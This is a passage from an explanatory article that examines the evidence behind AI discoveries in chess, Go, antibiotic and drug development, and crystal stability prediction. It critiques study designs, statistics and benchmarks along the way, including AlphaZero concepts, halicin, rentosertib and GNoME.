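novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuʰᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵃᵢ‖²

The coefficients β and γ set how much of each direction to use. Each term is the smallest error achievable in rebuilding the vector, so a positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild it more accurately. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

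A concept can pass the novelty test even if human games contain much of it. Suppose the human directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), AlphaZero's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the concept vector is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Reconstructing the concept vector leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64 with the human directions and 0.6² = 0.36 with AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28, so the concept passes. The researchers also derived the concept vectors from AlphaZero's games, which may favour AlphaZero's directions even for an idea that every grandmaster knows.

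### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same one. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

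In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and slowly transfers its pieces to the other side of the board. In another position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. According to Schut and colleagues, White would be losing if that pawn had not advanced.

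| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version by Schut and colleagues reports a score of 44% for the fourth grandmaster after teaching, which matches 7 of 16. The final version counts one fewer puzzle, which makes little difference.

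All four grandmasters improved. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve by luck one time in 16. Treating every puzzle as a separate trial gives a 95% confidence interval for the improvement of roughly 4 to 40 percentage points, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because puzzles for the same player and concept aren't independent. The first grandmaster accounts for nearly half of the extra correct answers. The other three went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a rise that chance could easily produce.

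The results by concept are less decisive than the paper suggests. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average about seven standard errors above zero. But the counts and average they report require a standard error of at least 0.32. The least variable results that match them are gains of two puzzles on five concepts, gains of one on three, no change on three and losses of one on two. The average is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which still suggests a real improvement, but far less strongly.

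Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions need a larger study. They also warn that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. They argue that players at this level already look for unobvious moves and may be harder to prime, which is plausible but untested. The study had no untaught comparison group. But the grandmasters had studied different concepts, so as a control, each could also have solved puzzles for a concept that only another had studied. If they had improved just as much on those puzzles, general priming would better explain the improvement.

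Players also solved different puzzles before and after the teaching. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but with only four per concept, one set could easily be harder by chance. In a larger study, half the players could take the two sets in the opposite order.

### Learning AlphaZero's moves or learning chess

The study's strongest evidence supports the claim that the concepts are present in AlphaZero. Researchers used a vector found in one position to find other positions, and these had enough in common that a student network trained on some of them did better on the rest. The grandmasters' improvement also supports the claim.

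There is less evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts, because Schut and colleagues amplified vectors only for concepts that people had already labelled. A vector that separates preferred lines from rejected ones might track a side effect of good play. Amplifying the new vectors would be a fairly direct way to test whether AlphaZero uses them.

The grandmasters' reactions support the claim of novelty better than the novelty score does. They solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first and described moves as "something new" and "not natural". The researchers say these plans often combine familiar parts in surprising ways. They also concede that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. To find out, they graphed how often new and familiar concepts occur together. The graph linked the concept behind the bishop move to gaining space and recapturing pieces,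 which gives a rough idea of the concept but doesn't define it.

The study hardly tests whether the concepts are true of chess. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero without learning to play better. Schut and colleagues checked AlphaZero's evaluations of the puzzles by having it play against itself, but they didn't exclude puzzles in which another move was about as good, and some puzzles had several viable moves. One grandmaster thought that one of AlphaZero's moves, which led to a draw, was wrong in practice. That may be because AlphaZero aims for perfect play, while a human player may set problems for an opponent who is tired or short of time.

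Near-equal moves are common in high-level chess. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025), 64% of positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship had an evaluation within one pawn of equality. Barthelemy models the probability that a player chooses the best move over the second best as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the difference between their evaluations and Δ₀ reflects the player's skill. For experts, Δ₀ is about a tenth of a pawn. Such a player would choose correctly 62% of the time between moves that differ by a twentieth of a pawn. In a puzzle like that, a failure to find AlphaZero's move says little about what the player understands.

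A stronger chess program could distinguish equally good alternatives from real mistakes. The puzzles are public, so anyone could compare AlphaZero's moves with those of Stockfish 18, which Press and Golubev described as the strongest engine at the time. The grandmasters' individual answers are private, so only the researchers could rescore them.

Playing out games would be another check. Two equally strong programs could play 400 games from the position after AlphaZero's move and 400 from the position after the main alternative move. A difference of ten percentage points in the average score would be nearly three standard errors, or more if many games were drawn. The programs should be trained differently from AlphaZero so that they are less likely to share its errors.

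These checks would confirm individual moves. To confirm a concept, an examiner would need to say what kind of position it covers and what should happen there. One prediction might be that returning the queen to c1 keeps an advantage that the direct attack loses. The examiner could use the vector to pick new positions, write down the prediction, and only then consult another program.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

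The evidence from Go covers far more players and moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million decisions by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. Decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these became associated with better decisions.

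*Computers and chess masters* describes a similar finding by Choi and colleagues. Move quality was fairly stable until a free AI program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off within two years at a total gain of two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The timing suggests that AI caused the improvement, and a natural experiment strengthens the case. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new AI software, didn't improve significantly, while peers with access did. The grandmaster test lacked this kind of comparison group. The comparison is imperfect because army service may have reduced practice of every kind, and because a real improvement in a small group can fail to reach statistical significance.

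It is harder to show that players learned something true, because Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge the moves. Professionals who train with programs like KataGo would score higher by copying them, even where the programs are wrong. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that players may be copying AI solutions. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain their results, but a player who thoroughly understood KataGo's approach could still share its errors. The summary of the published version says only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

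Some of the programs' ideas have become standard. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, gives examples in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over centuries. It later abandoned some of them for its own, which top professionals now study and play. Silver says that move 37 has also entered Go knowledge. The move was a shoulder hit, a diagonal approach to an enemy stone. Players had learned to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Silver is more optimistic about the move's influence than Kim, who doubts that players know how to generalise it.

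Professionals have a strong incentive to drop openings that lose games, so adoption is some evidence that these ideas work. But as KataGo's misjudgement of rings showed, competition exposes only the mistakes that opponents know how to exploit. The Go record is therefore good evidence that professionals improved by learning from AI, but much weaker evidence for any one idea they adopted.

### Does an explanation work in other positions?

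Press and Golubev propose a separate test for single ideas. Someone explaining a chess move can always find something true to say about the board, but it may have nothing to do with why the move is good. Their test therefore scores an explanation by how well its idea, which they call a motif, separates other good positions from bad ones.

They start with a position from a master game in which the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and a weaker move loses it. Stockfish continues the game in several ways after each move, which produces a set of good positions and a set of bad ones. A language model sees four of each and writes a motif as a short program that returns true or false for any board. The researchers then test the motif on 24 boards that the model hasn't seen:

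- eight good positions
- eight bad positions that follow the weaker move
- eight "nearby negatives", which begin with the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake.

The motif generalisation score is the lowest of the motif's accuracies on the three groups. For one position, a model might propose "Black has a pawn on d6" as the motif because this is true of all the good examples and none of the bad ones. The pawn is probably also on d6 in the nearby negatives, because they share the early moves of the good lines. If the motif is right on all 16 ordinary boards and wrong on all eight nearby negatives, it scores zero.

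Language models did badly when asked for motifs directly. The best of eight averaged 0.173, and Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 0.031. Press and Golubev got better results with a method called BinProp, in which a model proposes general motifs and a program counts how often each occurs in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For instance, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps the motifs that are more common in winning positions, then selects those that best fit the move in question. It raised every model's average, and Fable 5's became the highest at 0.296. It also raised every model's average in Go, where KataGo evaluated the positions.

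These averages are still low. Random answers would score about 0.35 on average, even though the score is the lowest of three accuracies. Many motifs do worse because they give the same answer on neighbouring boards, which can reduce the score to zero. But a few motifs score 0.875, which random answers would equal or beat only about once in 23,000 attempts. An examiner judging whether an idea is sound should therefore look at that motif's own score, and test the motif again on new positions if it was the best of many.

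Fifteen titled chess players also compared pairs of explanations without seeing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%), which only weakly supports the score. In another experiment, sets of motifs with higher scores more often matched Stockfish's choice between two continuations, with a correlation of 0.66. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers had also used Stockfish to determine which positions were good when they calculated the scores.

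Press and Golubev test whether an idea holds on the board, which the AlphaZero study left mostly untested. They don't claim that the motifs reproduce an engine's internal reasoning. The two methods could be combined. An AlphaZero concept vector gives every position a number, so researchers could choose a cut-off and treat the vector as a motif. If it matched good positions and excluded nearby negatives, according to Stockfish's evaluations, that would be evidence that the concept describes chess and not just AlphaZero's preferences. Researchers could then play out games to check the positions where Stockfish itself might be wrong.

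## What does the record in drug discovery show?

Checking a claim about a drug takes far longer than replaying a chess position, because someone has to make or buy the compound and test it on bacteria or cells, then on animals and finally on patients. Drug-discovery models are superhuman in the sense that they can search far more compounds than people can. One antibiotic model scored 12,076,365 compounds, which would take a laboratory 33 years to test at a thousand a day. But an experienced chemist may judge any single compound better than the model does, and may see at once that it would poison the liver.

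A compound can work even if the idea that led to it is wrong. Suppose a network gives a compound a high score because it contains a certain ring of atoms, and the compound does kill bacteria. The ring may be irrelevant, and the compound may work because of a greasy tail that tended to appear with such rings in the training data. In that case, a chemist who designed the next hundred compounds around the ring would be keeping the wrong feature.

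### Halicin, found without a reason

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, tested 2,335 compounds and found that 120 stopped the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from growing. They used the results to train a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and passes information between neighbouring atoms before it produces a score. They then used the network to rank about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates from an existing library.

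Of the 99 high-scoring compounds tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only two of the 63 lowest-scoring compounds. Without the low-scoring compounds as a control, nobody could tell whether the network had helped or whether half the library would have worked anyway. Some of the successes were probably easy to predict, because the drug library included antibiotics related to ones the network had trained on.

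Halicin, which researchers had studied as a diabetes drug, was a harder case because it doesn't resemble conventional antibiotics. In mice, it treated infections with *Clostridioides difficile* and with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists all the usual drugs. Stokes and colleagues also searched more than 107 million molecules from another database and tested 23 that the network predicted would be antibacterial. Eight of them killed bacteria or stopped their growth.

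Halicin works in mice, but the network gave only a score for it and no explanation to confirm, so researchers had to look for the mechanism in the laboratory. Halicin seems to disturb the electrochemical gradient across a bacterium's membrane, which the bacterium needs to store energy. Descriptions of how it works still differ. Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* describes halicin as specific to Gram-negative bacteria, which have thin cell walls. But *C. difficile* is Gram-positive, and *Halicin* (2025), a Moroccan laboratory study, found that halicin also inhibits the Gram-positive *Staphylococcus aureus*. *Thiazolyl-Methylthio-1,3,4-Thiadiazole Hybrids as Halicin Analogues with Antimicrobial and Antibiofilm Activities* (2026) calls halicin a siderophore, a molecule that binds iron, which may be compatible with the effect on the membrane.

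### Testing the reason as well as the compound

James Collins's laboratory at MIT, which had helped find halicin, next tried to extract the reasons for a model's predictions as well. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises the work, which Felix Wong and colleagues published in *Nature*. The researchers tested 39,312 compounds on *S. aureus*, and about 500 (1.3%) stopped its growth. They also measured whether the compounds killed human liver, muscle and lung cells. The team trained separate graph networks on each set of results and used them to score 12 million compounds. They kept the 3,646 that had high predicted antibiotic activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and the chemical properties that drugs usually need.

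They then looked for each compound's rationale, the part of the molecule responsible for most of its score. A program removes some atoms and bonds and has the network score what remains. Suppose a whole compound scores 0.60. If removing a side chain lowers the score to 0.58, the chain hardly matters and the program leaves it out. If removing a chlorine atom lowers the score to 0.15, the program puts the chlorine back and cuts somewhere else. It continues until it has a small piece that keeps most of the score. There are too many sequences of cuts to try them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used, to concentrate on the promising ones.

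A rationale is therefore a finding about what the network uses, not about bacteria. It may be wrong even about the network, because the network learned from whole compounds and may score fragments unreliably.

The team computed rationales for 380 compounds and tested 283 compounds on *S. aureus*. If they had picked 283 at random from their original collection, they could have expected about four to work. The compounds that worked were disproportionately from the structural classes that the rationales had predicted, and Wong and Collins conclude that the approach "substantially increases true discovery rates". This is one of the few direct tests of reasons extracted from a model, because the researchers used the reasons to predict which compounds would work, and the experiment could have shown that the prediction was wrong.

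The result supports the modest claim that compounds containing this substructure are more likely to stop *S. aureus*, but it doesn't establish that the substructure causes the effect. Compounds with the same rationale also resemble each other in other ways, and if they had higher scores than the other compounds, that alone might explain why more of them succeeded. Chemists could distinguish these possibilities by making closely matched compounds. If the substructure matters, activity should disappear when they alter it and mostly remain when they alter the rest of the molecule.

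The team concentrated on two compounds with the same rationale. Both killed methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA), a common cause of dangerous infections in hospitals. The Broad Institute reports that each reduced the bacteria tenfold in mice with skin infections and in mice with deeper infections, but Wong and Collins mention mouse results only for the first compound. A tenfold reduction is a good result for a new class of compound, but it falls short of a cure because a tenth of the bacteria survive.

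Laboratory experiments were again needed to find out how the compounds kill bacteria. They appear to disrupt the gradient across the bacterial membrane while sparing human membranes, and Wong says that the evidence for this is "pretty strong". The networks could not have supplied that explanation, because their inputs were chemical structures and their training data recorded only whether bacteria or human cells survived. Wong and Collins call the models "mechanism agnostic". They add that predictions for a dish may not hold in the presence of blood proteins, which can bind a drug before it reaches any bacteria. The experiment supports little more than the conclusion of the antibiotics consultant Lynn Silver, who says in a comment printed with their summary that the system "may well improve the odds" compared with random screening.

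### Killing bacteria is not curing patients

Many chemicals that kill bacteria make poor medicines. AMR.Solutions' *Chemicals vs. drugs (Part 1)* (2020) discusses halicin alongside bacitracin and colistin, two antibiotics that doctors have used for decades. Bacitracin is no longer accepted as an injected drug, and the blog argues that colistin is so toxic that it should no longer count as a drug for intravenous use.

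Six years after its discovery, halicin is still mostly a laboratory compound. *Halicin* found that it took 16 to 64 micrograms of the compound per millilitre to stop Gram-negative bacteria, including drug-resistant ones from Moroccan patients. Chemists are still making variants in search of something better. The evidence for halicin comes from tests in bacteria and mice, although *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* (2026) introduces it as an example of AI's "clinically and biologically confirmed" candidates.

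Wong's team passed its findings to Phare Bio, a non-profit that Collins co-founded, for further study. In December 2025, Phare Bio announced a partnership with the drug company Basilea to develop a new antibiotic and take it into clinical trials. That project targets Gram-negative bacteria, whereas the compounds from the *Nature* study act on Gram-positive ones.

Newer projects use tests somewhat closer to a patient. *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea* (Nahas, 2026) reports that researchers used AI to choose a drug candidate from 6 million molecules and cured an infection with it in a small device that imitates human tissue. The company Radical Numerics has given a patient phages designed by its model Omnii-1. *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the phages eliminated the patient's *E. coli* in a laboratory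 test. The company has not said whether the patient got better.

### Predicting a fit without looking at the lock

A laboratory can test an antibiotic on bacteria overnight. Many drug-discovery models instead predict whether a compound will bind to a protein, and developers first judge them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Some models have scored well for reasons largely unrelated to binding.

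*Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance of deep learning in structure-based virtual screening* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined networks that receive a three-dimensional picture of a compound in a protein's pocket. When Chen and colleagues removed the protein from the picture, the networks still separated binders from non-binders about as well. Binding depends on the protein as well as the compound, so the networks must have relied on something other than the fit between the two. Villuri and colleagues used the same kind of control when they removed the premises from a logic question.

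The cause was the design of the test. Chemists have published many measurements of compounds that bind to a given protein, but far fewer of compounds that don't. The benchmark therefore included decoys, which a program selected to match the real binders in properties such as weight but differ from them in structure. Nobody had tested most of the decoys; the benchmark's makers assumed that they wouldn't bind. A network could score well by learning what the selection program tended to pick. The real binders were also often similar to one another in structure, so a network trained on some could recognise others.

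Newer models predict a protein's shape and the position of a compound in it together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether such models, including AlphaFold 3, change their predictions when the features that cause binding are removed. The researchers took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy, and changed the amino acids that hold ATP in place. In one version they replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold ATP, and in another with phenylalanine, which is so bulky that it fills the pocket. The models often still put ATP where it had been, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's.

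The models had placed ATP correctly in the natural protein, so they would have scored full marks on an ordinary benchmark. They may still be very useful for natural proteins, which resemble those in the training data. But drug designers often want to know what happens when a binding site changes, for instance when a mutation makes a tumour resistant to treatment. A model that has memorised where ATP usually goes will give them the wrong answer without warning.

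A benchmark can also reward the wrong quantity. Developers often score a predicted position by its root-mean-square deviation,

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

where d₁ is the distance between the first atom's predicted and true positions, and N is the number of atoms. Niazi (2026), in *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, describes a set of checks called PoseBusters, which found that several models with competitive RMSDs produced chemically impossible molecules, with wrong bond lengths or colliding atoms. Newer models pass these checks much more often. Niazi also mentions PLINDER, a data set that keeps similar proteins and compounds from appearing in both training and test data.

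Test sets can also cover less than their size suggests. Niazi reports that the model Boltz-2 outperformed all the entries in a blind test of binding strength with 140 pairs of proteins and compounds, but those pairs involved only two proteins. The test is reasonable evidence of how well the model ranks compounds for those two proteins, but weak evidence of how well it will do on other proteins. Niazi judges that success on old data does not reliably predict success on new compounds, and that researchers seriously underreport the failures.

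### From a ranked gene to a patient's lungs

Rentosertib has gone through more stages of testing than any of the compounds above, and a model helped choose what it should act on as well as design it. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually replaces the lung. Untreated patients typically live two or three years after diagnosis. The examiners want to know whether patients live longer and breathe better, but at each stage they measured a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for those outcomes.

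| Stage | Result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computer ranking | The enzyme TNIK ranked first | The ranking draws partly on what scientists write about |
| Test on the enzyme | Rentosertib blocks TNIK at low concentrations | It blocks other enzymes too |
| Cells | Less of a protein typical of scar-forming cells | A dish has no immune system or blood supply |
| Mice and rats | Less scarring | Researchers induce the animals' disease artificially |
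| Phase 1 trials | Healthy volunteers tolerated the drug | They had no scarring to treat |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients | Lung capacity rose at the top dose | Small groups, 12 weeks |
| Phase 3 trial, about 320 patients | Under way since September 2026 | Success would not show that TNIK is the reason |

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the stages up to phase 1 in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Most of them work for Insilico Medicine, the company developing the drug. Its software PandaOmics combined measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how genes interact, and text from publications, trials and grant applications. The researchers restricted the search to kinases, a family of proteins, and filtered for new targets that a small molecule could reach. TNIK ranked first. Scientists had already linked it to several processes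 that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

To validate the software, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This is a sensible guard against leakage, but it measures whether the software can anticipate the industry's interests, and many of the targets that companies take up turn out to be useless. Ren and colleagues also say that TNIK was "independently predicted" as a target related to ageing. They cite the same paper for this prediction and for their own AI pipeline, so the two predictions probably share many errors.

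A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first batch bound TNIK strongly but made bad drugs, because liver enzymes broke them down quickly and they barely dissolved. The researchers had to improve them to get rentosertib. According to Ren and colleagues, people chose the protein family, the pocket and the features that the molecules should have. *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the later trial, nevertheless says that both the target and the design came "entirely" from artificial intelligence.

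Rentosertib halves TNIK's activity at 31 nanomolar, a lower concentration than for any other kinase the team measured. But at somewhat higher concentrations it also blocks several other kinases, most of which have known roles in scarring. One is a receptor for TGF-β, a signalling protein that is one of the main drivers of the disease. The drug could therefore work in patients even if the software was wrong about TNIK.

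Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this. They used a genetic method instead of the drug to reduce the amount of TNIK in lung cells, and saw changes similar to those the drug produced. That is a better test of the target than any experiment with rentosertib, because it doesn't depend on what else the drug blocks. But it was done in a dish. Animal studies come closer to the disease, though their results can depend on which animals researchers use. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another drug that reduced scarring in irradiated animals when treatment began on the day of irradiation, but did nothing for late-stage scarring caused by the chemical bleomycin.

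The first human trials enrolled healthy volunteers, 78 in the main study, and mainly tested the drug's safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that over 12 weeks, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL at the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo.

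A rise would be remarkable. Yang and colleagues note that the two established drugs only slow the decline. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and each group had just 17 or 18 patients. The trial report in *Nature Medicine* gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. The difference between the groups is 118.7 mL, and combining the two intervals gives an uncertainty of about

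√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

in either direction, where 87.5 and 95.9 are half the widths of the intervals. The true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 250 mL. The top dose was also the best-looking of three, which makes an overestimate more likely. MedPath reports that signs of scarring and inflammation in patients' samples improved more at higher doses, which is some reason to think that the effect is real.

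The phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. If half receive placebo and lung capacity varies as much between patients as it did in phase 2a, the uncertainty will shrink from 130 mL to about 40 mL. It will probably be somewhat larger, because patients' lung capacities diverge more over a year than over 12 weeks. A clear success would be very good evidence that the drug helps. To find out whether it helps by blocking TNIK, researchers could test other TNIK blockers that affect different sets of enzymes, or a chemically similar compound that doesn't block TNIK.

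In 2026, researchers also assessed rentosertib with an ageing clock, a model that estimates a person's biological age from measurements such as proteins in the blood. They were using one model's output to help judge a drug that other models designed. An ageing clock is trained to recognise which measurements accompany age in untreated people. A drug can change those measurements without changing how fast anyone ages, just as hair dye could lower the reading of a clock that relied on hair colour. Rentosertib reduces inflammation, and many proteins that rise with age also rise with inflammation, so a lower reading would be hard to interpret unless it also predicted which patients stayed healthier.

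### Forty per cent of ten

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives the fullest count of how these drugs fare in trials. Twenty-one of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1 succeeded, which is well above the industry's historical average and is the source of the often-quoted range of 80 to 90%. Four of the ten that had completed phase 2 succeeded, which is close to the historical average for that phase.

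Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug, and phase 2 is usually the first proper test of whether it works against the disease. These figures may mean that the models have learned to design molecules with good chemical properties but are no better than people at choosing drug targets. That fits rentosertib's history, in which chemical flaws were visible early and it is still unclear whether the target was the right one. But ten trials are too few to establish this, because four successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. It would take results from about 170 drugs to have a good chance of distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 30% one.

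The count also mixes different kinds of discovery. For some of these drugs a model chose the target, for others it designed the molecule, and for others it matched an old drug to a new disease. Companies decide when to announce a result and whether to call a drug AI-discovered. Several of the researchers, including Jayatunga, worked for Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies, so a second count by someone else would be useful, though the unfavourable phase 2 figure suggests that they weren't simply promoting the field.

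The failures are informative when companies describe them. Verge Genomics used machine learning on tissue from patients with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and picked an enzyme called PIKfyve as its target. It tested a drug that blocks the enzyme in patients, but ended the programme in December 2024 because the drug showed no benefit. PIKfyve may have been the wrong target, or the drug may have reached the nerves in too small a dose or too late in the disease to help. Successful and failed trials both test a drug in a group of patients, so a drug can fail even if the reason for trying it was right.

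Recursion's experience with a drug called REC-994 is a reason to read rentosertib's phase 2a figures cautiously. The company used software to compare images of diseased and treated cells, and it tested REC-994 in a trial for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. The drug met its safety goal in 62 patients, and scans suggested that lesions had shrunk at the higher dose. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up had not confirmed the trend.

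### An Alzheimer's signal in the blood

Models can also help researchers find signs of disease, not just drugs. Goodfire and the biology company Prima Mente announced one such sign in January 2026. Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on data from DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and the model could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. Researchers found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. As far as they knew, nobody had proposed fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's.

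The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that uses fragment lengths, and reported that it generalized better to a separate group of patients than classifiers based on other signals. This was the right next step because anyone with a sequencing machine can test a claim about blood samples without access to Pleiades.

An artifact could still hold up in a second group of patients. Fragment lengths depend partly on how long a blood sample stands before processing, and on the tube and chemicals used. If, in both groups, memory clinics handled the patients' blood and a research centre handled the volunteers', the classifier might be detecting the difference in handling. Researchers could rule this out by drawing blood from patients and healthy people of the same age at the same clinics, and having staff who don't know the diagnoses process all the samples together. Including people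 with other brain diseases would show whether the signal is specific to Alzheimer's or appears whenever brain cells die. To learn whether the signal predicts the disease, they would have to measure fragment lengths in healthy people and wait several years to see who develops it.

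## What does the record in materials prediction show?

Testing a new crystal takes much less time than testing a new drug. A chemist can mix a few powders, bake them and measure the product within a day or two. But models propose crystals far faster than chemists can test them. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2023, screened more than a billion candidates and listed about 381,000 as stable. Laboratories have made only a tiny fraction of these. When researchers have made predicted crystals, the disputes have mostly been about what the product was and whether it was already known.

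### What a prediction of stability means

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. It should last if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by regrouping into other crystals. Researchers therefore compare a candidate with its best rivals:

ΔE = E(candidate) − (x₁E₁ + x₂E₂ + …)

Each E is an energy per atom, and x₁ is the share of the atoms that would go into the first rival. The rivals are the known crystals that together give the lowest total energy for the same atoms. If ΔE is below zero, the candidate is stable as far as anyone knows.

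Suppose a candidate has equal numbers of X and Y atoms and an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Its atoms could regroup into equal amounts of X₃Y, at −0.80 eV, and XY₃, at −1.10 eV. That mixture averages −0.95 eV, so the candidate is 0.05 eV (50 meV) lower and counts as stable. If someone later finds a form of XY₃ at −1.24 eV, the mixture will average −1.02 eV and the candidate will no longer count as stable.

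A crystal is on the convex hull if no other crystal or mixture of crystals with the same overall composition has lower energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that GNoME's discoveries pushed at least 5,000 crystals previously thought stable off the hull, and that later discoveries could do the same to GNoME's. Being on the hull also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make a crystal, and some crystals exist despite being off it, such as diamond, which has slightly higher energy than graphite.

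### A check that shares the model's errors

Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT). It treats the electrons in a crystal as a cloud of varying density, which is much easier than tracking each electron. But it needs an approximate formula, called a functional, for how the electrons affect one another. A DFT simulation of a single crystal often takes days, according to Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*.

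Merchant and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to predict the DFT result. They started with about 69,000 crystals whose energies others had already calculated. They used the networks to pick promising candidates, calculated those candidates' energies with DFT, and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

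That 80% measures how often the networks agree with DFT, not how often a laboratory could make the crystal. If DFT misjudges a family of crystals, networks trained on its results will learn the same mistake, and further DFT calculations will confirm it.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes two probable errors of this kind at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. DFT puts LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, although chemists have often made it. This made a competing compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable, but the A-Lab's attempts to make it always produced LaMnO₃ instead. In the other case, poorly chosen settings for ytterbium made a well-known oxide look less stable than it is, so YbMoO₄ wrongly appeared to be a good target.

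Merchant and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating some calculations with a more accurate functional. They found that 84% of the crystals with two or three elements stayed stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element crystals they tested. This is good evidence that most of the predictions don't depend on one functional. But the new calculations still described crystals at absolute zero, with each atom in a fixed place, and that assumption has caused most of the problems with claims that the crystals are new.

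### Atoms that share places

In table salt, sodium and chlorine alternate on a regular grid. If a chemist replaces some of the sodium with potassium, the grid stays regular, but the potassium and remaining sodium atoms share the sodium positions at random. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain this kind of random arrangement, which is called disorder.

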